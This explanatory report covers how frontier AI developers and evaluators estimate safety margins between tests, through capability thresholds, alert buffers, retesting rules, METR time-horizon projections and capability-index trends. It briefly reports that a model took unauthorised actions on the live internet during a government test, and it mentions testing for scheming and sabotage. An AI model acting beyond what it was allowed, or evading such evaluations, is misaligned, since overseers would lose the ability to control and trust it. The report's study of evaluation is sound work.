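# How AI developers estimate safety margins between external evaluations and audits

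## Safety margins and why they are estimated between checks

An AI model's safety margin is an estimate of how far the model is from posing an unacceptable risk, given its safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, rely on such estimates when deciding whether to continue training a model, let their own staff use it or release it. These companies and the outside bodies that check their work test a model thoroughly only from time to time. The model and its safeguards change in the weeks or months between tests, so the company has to estimate the margin from older evidence.

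The margin has two parts. The first is the gap between what the model can do and a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The second is the strength of the safeguards that keep people from misusing a dangerous ability and keep the model from acting on it by itself. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

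In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), assessors start with inherent risk, the risk before safeguards. They accept a model that falls short of every dangerous capability level, since it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If a model has reached such a level, they then assess residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards working, and their decision depends largely on how good those safeguards are.

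Safeguards can weaken even when a model's abilities stay the same. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Any estimate of the safety margin that assumed those filters were on was too high for those conversations, regardless of the models' abilities.

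### Thresholds, alerts and buffers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. Most describe an ability in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another covers AI research, and Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubled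 the pace of AI progress. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

A developer that waits until a test shows that a model has reached the threshold learns of the danger only after it has arrived. Developers may therefore set a lower alert threshold, and the deliberate gap between the two is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, in case a model reaches those levels before the next full assessment. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, gave the buffer the same purpose and tied it to the time between rounds of evaluation.

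Suppose a developer scores its models on an index of dangerous capability, with the capability threshold at 100 points and the alert threshold at 90. If its latest model scores 85, that model is 15 points below the capability threshold and 5 below the alert threshold. The buffer between the two thresholds is 10 points.

Whether 10 points is enough depends on how fast capability grows and how often the developer tests. If capability rises by *r* points a month and full tests come every *T* months, the buffer *b* has to satisfy *b* ≥ *r* × *T*. The worst case is a model that scores just under 90 and so triggers no alert. If it gains 1.5 points a month and the developer tests every six months, it will score just under 99 at the next test, which is still within the buffer. At 2 points a month, it gains 12 points and passes 100 before the next test. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust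 its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small.

So a buffer is only as good as the forecast of growth behind it, and that forecast can be rough. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold scaling buffer mentioned in its earlier policy. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and its staff had relied on observation and rough prediction instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

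A more basic objection is that dangerous abilities may not line up on a scale at all. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a buffer works only if some milder, measurable ability reliably appears before the dangerous one. If one underlying improvement produces both at once, a model could go from 85 to past 100 without anyone seeing a 90. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) grant that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door, but they doubt that anyone can yet rigorously establish such an order for the abilities that matter.

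When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's assessors analyse how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed. They then draw up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means that the company can change a threshold its own model has reached.

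Developers seldom publish a safety margin as a number. They mostly state it as a judgement, such as "low risk" or "threshold not reached". Anthropic's verdict in one risk assessment was "Very low, but higher than for previous models." In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such verdicts show whether the margin grew or shrank but give very little information about how much.

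Developers estimate safety margins partly because nobody has settled how to turn their thresholds into measurements. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark numbers. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

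Judging whether a model has crossed a safety threshold has also become harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Evaluations, system cards and audits

The main evidence about capability comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would contribute to severe harm. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure. Evaluators first identify ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model should be able to do if it could do the harmful ones. Next, they try to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation, a process called elicitation.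 If the model succeeds, the developer acts on the result, for example by delaying release until it has dealt with the risk. To anticipate the abilities of future models, evaluators use the same procedure to test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

Completing one of these tasks proves that a model can do it. Failure is weaker evidence, because the evaluators may have missed the prompt or tool that would have let the model succeed. A score of 85 on the invented scale therefore means "at least 85".

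Developers usually report such results in a system card, a document published alongside a new model that describes its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. In them, it weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards together. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, covers each threat in turn. Its chapter on sabotage by AI systems, for instance, describes how the harm might happen, which models are relevant, and then the evidence on what they can do and how they behave.

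In an internal evaluation, the developer's staff run the tests. They know the model best and can test it whenever they like, but their employer's plans depend on the result. In an external evaluation, an independent body runs its own tests. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page names METR among the organisations that have tested its models, along with the British and American government institutes. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models scheme against or deceive their users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during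 one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

An audit is an independent examination of whether a developer has met a standard or kept its commitments. Anthropic's policy provides for an audit about once a year, in which a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. A developer could pass that audit with a badly mistaken estimate of its safety margin. The policy separately provides for external review of the substance of Risk Reports, in which reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and say where they disagree.

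Companies also review themselves. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team each reviewed the argument, and both saw the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. An outside check is any evaluation, review or audit by a body independent of the developer, so only METR's review counts as one, no matter how thorough the internal review may have been.

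### How a gap opens after each check

A test result describes one version of a model on one date, tested with the tools the testers had. It starts to go out of date immediately, most obviously because training continues. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, and further training on the same base can produce a noticeably better one. Google DeepMind treats versions that come mainly from one foundational training run as the same model. It uses lighter checks, such as general benchmarks and shortened versions of its early warning tests, to decide whether a later version needs a full assessment. Its rules for retesting, like those of other developers, allow considerable discretion, so the version in use may not have been fully tested.

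Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top public line, and which it did not plan to release. Developers publish system cards with releases, so outsiders cannot count on one for such a model. Google DeepMind's Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) acknowledged in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large-scale internal use can itself pose risk once models can greatly speed up AI research. The company extended its safety case reviews, which examine a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to cover that use. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly.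 That determination may come well after staff start using the model.

A model can become more capable without retraining when the tools and prompts around it improve. Barnett and Thiergart describe an older case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws on a security benchmark. With better tooling from a later project, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that newer models may depend less on such help, but a developer relying on an old score still has to allow for the possibility that better tooling has since made the model more capable.

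Testing more often would narrow the gap, but full tests are slow and take skilled people away from other work. In 2024, Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months, and its teams finished one round three days late because they were still refining their elicitation. Some of those evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answered. In response, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That seems defensible, but with growth of 1.5 points a month on the invented scale, it doubles the buffer the developer needs, from 4.5 points to 9.

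Publication adds a further delay. Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 covered the period to 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest lag its policy permits. Outside checks tend to take longer. METR published its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 on 19 May, and its review of part of Anthropic's February report on 8 May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

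### From measurement to correction

Between external checks, developers estimate safety margins in a repeating cycle. They measure the model, then either project the result forward or compare the new version with the old one. They act on the estimate, have outsiders check it, and then correct it.

The invented developer runs a full evaluation in January and measures 85. By April it has a new checkpoint but no time for another full evaluation, so it projects three months of growth at 1.5 points a month and estimates 89.5. It could instead have compared the two versions on ordinary benchmarks and argued that the new one is too similar to the old to have reached the alert threshold of 90. Since 89.5 is below the threshold, the company lets its researchers use the checkpoint under the existing safeguards and puts off the next full evaluation until July.

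In May an outside evaluator tests the April checkpoint and measures 93, which shows that the model was already past the alert threshold. The developer first replaces its estimate of 89.5 with 93 and begins the analysis that an alert requires. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, might have found this sooner.

The developer can also use the outside result to correct its estimation method as well as the number. Internal estimates tend to drift further from the true value the longer a developer goes without an outside check. The 3.5-point gap here has at least two possible explanations. One is that the developer's own testers drew less out of the model in January than the outsiders would have, so the true starting point was nearer 88.5. The growth rate can then stand, but every score from the old test needs raising. The other is that January's 85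 was right and capability rose by 8 points in three months. At that pace it would rise by 16 between six-monthly tests, and the 10-point buffer is too small.

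## When developers must test again

The invented developer put off its next full evaluation until July, six months after the one in January. Real policies set that date in three ways. A developer may have to test again when the computation used to train its model has grown by a certain multiple, when a certain number of months has passed, or when its own staff judge that the model has become materially more capable. Policies often combine these triggers. Since 2023, the largest developers have come to rely less on fixed numbers and more on judgement.

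### Compute, calendar and judgement

Compute rules are based on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and its algorithms also become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. A rule such as "test at every fourfold increase" works at any speed of progress, because the tests come sooner when training speeds up. It assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, so that one fourfold step cannot take a model from harmless to dangerous. The developer also has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved, which is partly guesswork. The rule also misses abilities gained outside training, such as those from the better tooling that helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit software flaws.

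A calendar rule catches gains of that kind, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has followed it. But the rule assumes a maximum rate of progress, and if progress is faster, the buffer becomes too small. When progress is slow, it makes staff repeat expensive tests on a model that has hardly changed.

A developer that uses its own judgement to decide when to test again can in principle respond to any kind of improvement at any speed. But it has to know roughly how capable a model is before deciding whether to test it properly. In practice it relies on evidence that is easy to gather, such as ordinary benchmarks and staff impressions, and this works only if those results rise when the dangerous ability does. A model that has improved sharply at virology and very little at anything else could be mistaken for a minor update. Outsiders also have trouble showing that a developer should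 have tested sooner, because the developer itself decides when a test is due, sometimes with a launch date approaching.

### The first numbers

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and another every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also set a sixfold buffer, deliberately larger than the fourfold step between tests. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

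OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, set a tighter compute threshold for retesting. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, was looser. The company said it was "aiming" to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate buffer to cover the gap between rounds but did not specify the buffer's size, and a sixfold buffer would only just have covered a sixfold increase in compute.

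In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger and replaced the three-month one with "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. The new wording is less exact because it doesn't specify whether a month with little improvement counts. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer and a rule reserving 1% of compute for elicitation with a request for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities.

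### Turning a multiple into months

A buffer stated in effective compute says nothing about time until someone supplies a rate of growth. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor *b* is

*m* = 12 × ln *b* / ln *g*

In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the pace of AI progress with a hypothetical baseline year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. The faster rate matters because such a doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

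| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow 2× (OpenAI's 2023 trigger) | Time to grow 4× (Anthropic's 2023 trigger) | Time to grow 6× (Anthropic's 2023 buffer, Google DeepMind's 2024 trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 81× a year | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

So a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months at the slower rate and just under five at the faster one.

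In the worst case under Anthropic's 2023 compute rule, a model falls just short of the alarm threshold on one test. By the next test, its compute has grown fourfold and is still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. The company then has 2.2 months at the slower rate, or 1.1 months at the faster rate, to run the test and respond before continued training uses up the rest of the buffer.

Under the calendar rule, a three-month interval allows a gain of 1.7-fold at the slower rate and threefold at the faster, both well within the sixfold buffer. A six-month interval allows threefold and ninefold gains, so at the faster rate a developer that relied on this interval alone could go from below the alarm to beyond the dangerous level between two tests. At that rate, the fourfold compute trigger would require a new test after 3.8 months, but only if the gains showed up as effective compute. Gains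 from better tools, which the calendar rule was meant to catch, might not.

### Why the numbers went

Anthropic gave mostly practical reasons. Besides the rushed tests and the unreliable buffer predictions, it found that research kept making the prescribed methods obsolete, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Its 2024 policy therefore asked staff to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This made the safety margin central to the argument, but let the staff making the case decide what distance was sufficient.

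Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, also dropped the implied promise to pause development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say that part of Anthropic's reasoning was that the old policy had created a bad incentive. Reaching one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic can now admit that its safety margin is shrinking with fewer consequences for itself, but outsiders have less assurance that it will then change what it does.

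Williams and Freund came to view the new policy fairly favourably because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises Anthropic would not keep. They object more to the loss of the pause commitment and the reliance on self-reporting than to the timing of tests. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so in their words it will "effectively be grading its own homework". That complaint applies especially to a retesting rule based on judgement, because whether anyone looks more closely depends on the company's opinion of its own model.

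Anthropic's case for dropping the compute multiple entirely is weaker than its case for a longer interval between tests. The policy could have kept a large multiple as a backstop, which would have required an extra test only when compute had grown a lot and staff had not called for a test themselves.

### The rules that replaced them

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets a schedule for reporting but no separate interval for testing. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and must include evaluation results for each model they cover, so the reporting schedule loosely determines when the company tests.

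Each report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this gap in version 3.4 so that staff could write a thorough report without incorporating last-minute changes. The report must cover every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

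The information in a report can therefore be about seven months old just before the next one appears: six months between reports plus 30 days of lag. At the two illustrative rates, effective compute would have grown 3.6-fold or 13-fold in that time.

Two rules for updates between reports are meant to cover this gap. The first requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis if it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second, the 30-day deadline for internal models, covers only risks from misalignment and automated research. A large gain in biological knowledge alone would therefore trigger an update for a public model but not for an internal one. This is reasonable as long as nobody steals the internal model or misuses it from inside the company.

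Anthropic has to compare a new model with those it has publicly analysed, not just with the previous version. Small improvements made without a published analysis therefore add up until the total is significant, even if each one could look too small to count when compared only with the version before it.

In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how it made any decisions since the previous report to use such higher-risk models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This gives the company a regular chance to notice that it underestimated a model's risk, although it is still reviewing its own decisions.

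OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework dropped the twofold multiple. The revised framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability (even if only OpenAI's staff use it), and any significant change in how an existing model is deployed. It covers small updates and distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. To keep up with frequent updates, OpenAI relies on automated tests that it can run often, and uses slower "deep dives" to check their results. The framework sets no fixed dates for testing, so if the automated tests miss an improvement, there is no scheduled check that might catch it.

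Google DeepMind has issued three new versions of its framework since May 2024, the latest in April 2026. The company uses lighter checks to decide whether a later version of a model needs a full assessment. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 framework an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

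### What the European code adds

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter allows all the triggers that the companies have used and requires signatories to explain their choices to a regulator, the European AI Office.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points set in its own framework. The code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, the compute the model uses when answering, or the tools and access it has. If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident raise concerns, the signatory must investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

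The code also requires developers to include a safety margin in their criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for changes after the assessment, such as new capabilities, and for safeguards that people get round. It must also allow for errors in the assessment itself, taking into account weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The invented developer, whose April estimate was 3.5 points too low, would have good reason to widen its next margin. The code sets no minimum size, so two signatories could choose very different margins for similar models.

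Developers record their conclusions in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office. The report must describe the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the argument, it must update the report. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better testing method could all be grounds. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. The code also requires developers to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

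This is closer to the mixture Anthropic used in 2023 than to the large developers' current policies. The decision to test again rests mostly on judgement, and a deadline limits how long a mistaken judgement can last.

### How the frameworks score

Frameworks vary widely in how much they commit developers to regular testing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers each scored different parts of the frameworks, and two more checked the results for consistency. Frameworks received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

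One criterion was evaluation frequency. Anthropic received 100% because it was the only company to specify both a fixed interval and a change in compute as triggers for testing. Naver, the South Korean internet company, received 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft received 75% for re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. G42 and Magic received 50%, and Google DeepMind received 10%. The other six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, received 0%, so the median was 5%.

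METR had found language on evaluation frequency in nine of the twelve policies, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, all of which score zero here. The two counts are compatible because a policy can discuss when to test without committing the company to a schedule.

Anthropic's perfect score is also out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still had the fourfold multiple and the six-month rule. Version 3.4 has neither, so it would presumably score lower on the same criterion.

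The scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with no stated interval may still test every week, while another may ignore its excellent schedule or run poor tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. Still, a written schedule gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and changes in wording can show how firm a commitment is. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that, once a model was in use, the company's safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Version 3.0 changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

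The frameworks are even vaguer about how much room a developer should leave below a threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored each company on the evidence that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within the level it is willing to accept. No company scored above 50%, and half scored 10% or less. For loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own actions, they could not tell from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind whether protective measures had to be in place before a model came within some margin of a critical capability.

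## Projecting capability forward from the last test

To decide how much room to leave below a threshold, a developer has to estimate how soon its models will reach it. The invented developer assumed that its models would keep gaining 1.5 points a month. In practice, developers and evaluators estimate growth from the length of task that successive models can complete, from scores on a capability index, from the results of smaller training runs, or from how well models predict text they have not seen. The last step is the same in each case:

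*time left* = (*threshold* − *current level*) / *growth rate*

If a measure of capability grows exponentially, the calculation has to use logarithms. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled at roughly regular intervals, so the formula becomes

*time left* = *doubling time* × log₂(*threshold* / *current level*)

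Suppose a model has a 4-hour horizon and its developer has set an alarm at 32 hours. The horizon has to double three times to reach the alarm. The developer's estimate of how long that will take depends on which of METR's doubling times it uses.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 4 hours to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
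| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

All three rates come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with a larger set of tasks. METR did not retest the oldest models, so for the longest trend it combined its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The trend since 2024 probably reflects current training methods better, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual release can change it more. A developer using the slowest rate would expect the alarm more than ten months later than one using the fastest.

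The starting level is uncertain too. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At a 131-day doubling time, a model at 12 hours would reach the 32-hour alarm in about six months. A model at 5 hours would need almost a year, and one at 66 hours would already be well past it.

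### What a time horizon measures

For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest take a person a few seconds, while the longest include AI research problems that can occupy an expert for a full working day. METR estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors. It then had the model attempt the tasks and fitted a logistic curve relating success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

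*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%.

METR expected the next models to have an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as their 50% horizon, which corresponds to *k* = 1. On that curve, a model with a 4-hour horizon completes 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It also completes about one in nine 32-hour tasks, even though its horizon is three doublings below the alarm. That success rate could be enough for someone who can run the model many times and keep an attempt that works.

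A time horizon set at a higher success rate would be more reassuring but harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

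METR considered two ways a model could contribute to catastrophe. It might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or acquire and defend the computers and money it needs to run independently of people. METR judged that a horizon below 20 hours was too short for either.

Its argument about research starts from the time it takes to check a model's work. Researchers working ten times as fast can spend at most a tenth of the time they used to spend on each piece of work. METR thought reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require models that work with almost no oversight, and a model that fails half of all 20-hour tasks is too unreliable for that.

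METR also observed that models do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. Some models that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This gap makes the 20-hour limit more cautious than it first appears. The limit is still a judgement, because METR had no example of a model that sped up research tenfold and so could not check such a model's time horizon.

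### How METR's 2025 projections turned out

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also covered "near-future models," according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR found that further incremental development was unlikely to create either danger. It defined incremental development as a gain no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. The projection has no date, so it can't be tested against the calendar. METR later acknowledged that defining the projection by the size of the gain risked circularity, since nobody knows whether the conclusion covers a new model until they have measured how much better it is.

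The November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead projected about six months ahead. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a slightly different starting horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models, and METR used each pair to project future horizons. It added 60 days of growth to each projection to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had a similarly capable model 60 days before release. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

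Extending the trend gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable ways of extending it would stay below 20 hours. METR assumed there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute.

The worst case was far above what METR's ordinary trends implied. Five months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes gives about 4.4 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or 6.4 hours if it doubles every four. Adding the 60 days raises the faster figure to about 9 hours. The rest of the gap comes from uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting horizon.

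OpenAI's next models stayed well below the worst case. Lee reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.2 was about 6 hours, half its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, reached about 6.5 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. That was roughly the level that the central trend, a four-month doubling time, implied for April. A developer that had planned around that trend would have expected this level about two months too late.

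The comparison is only approximate. METR changed its task set in January 2026, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. The later figures also cover only models that OpenAI released, while the projection was meant to cover unreleased models too. A stronger internal model could have come closer to the bound without outsiders knowing.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours, according to METR's record. This exceeded METR's worst-case projection for April. METR had made that projection only for OpenAI, so it didn't fail, but anyone who had used it as a ceiling for the whole industry would have been wrong within about four months.

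Capabilities were already growing faster than METR's long-run trend in 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared that year's models with a seven-month doubling curve and found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were all ahead of it. A developer that projects from an old trend needs a way to notice when the trend has changed.

### The slope of a capability index

Anthropic looks for such changes with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices combine many benchmarks into one score for each model, which helps when models have solved most of the tasks in any single test. They use item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

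In a simple version, each model has an ability *θ* and each benchmark has a difficulty *d*. The expected score is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. If a model scores well on benchmarks that most others fail, it gets a high ability score, even if nobody has run it on the easier ones.

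Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic puts these results on one scale with Epoch AI's public data. Relatively few results connect the two datasets, so a model's AECI score is not directly comparable with its score on Epoch's public index.

Anthropic then plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. It divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means progress has continued at the old rate, and a ratio of 2 means the rate has doubled.

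Only models that advance the frontier count towards this calculation. In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of eight of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about 1 point above the line. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not directly affect the slope ratio.

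Counting only the best models makes sense when the question is how dangerous the most capable one could be. But there are very few such models soon after the dividing date, so one large jump can produce a high ratio before anyone knows whether the pace has changed. An analyst who picks the date after seeing a jump is also more likely to find an acceleration than one who picks it beforehand.

Including unreleased models can also change the result. METR had access to them for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7.

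Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test that depends less on one chosen date. It fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper over time, to four measures of capability. It then compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. A steeper curve that merely follows noise in the old data will usually do badly on this test. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, the kind trained to work through a problem before answering.

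A developer can easily use the slope of a capability index to project a date. If an alarm threshold were 10 AECI points above the best current model, the developer would expect to reach it in about nine months at 13.6 points a year, or in four and a half months at twice that rate. Choosing the threshold is harder, because two models with the same AECI score can differ greatly in virology or hacking. The developer first has to find out how each dangerous ability varies with the index.

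The link is more direct for AI research, because part of Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress through automated research. A slope ratio near 2 is evidence that the pace has doubled, but it does not show why. A large purchase of computer chips could produce the same ratio without any automated research.

### Projecting from smaller training runs

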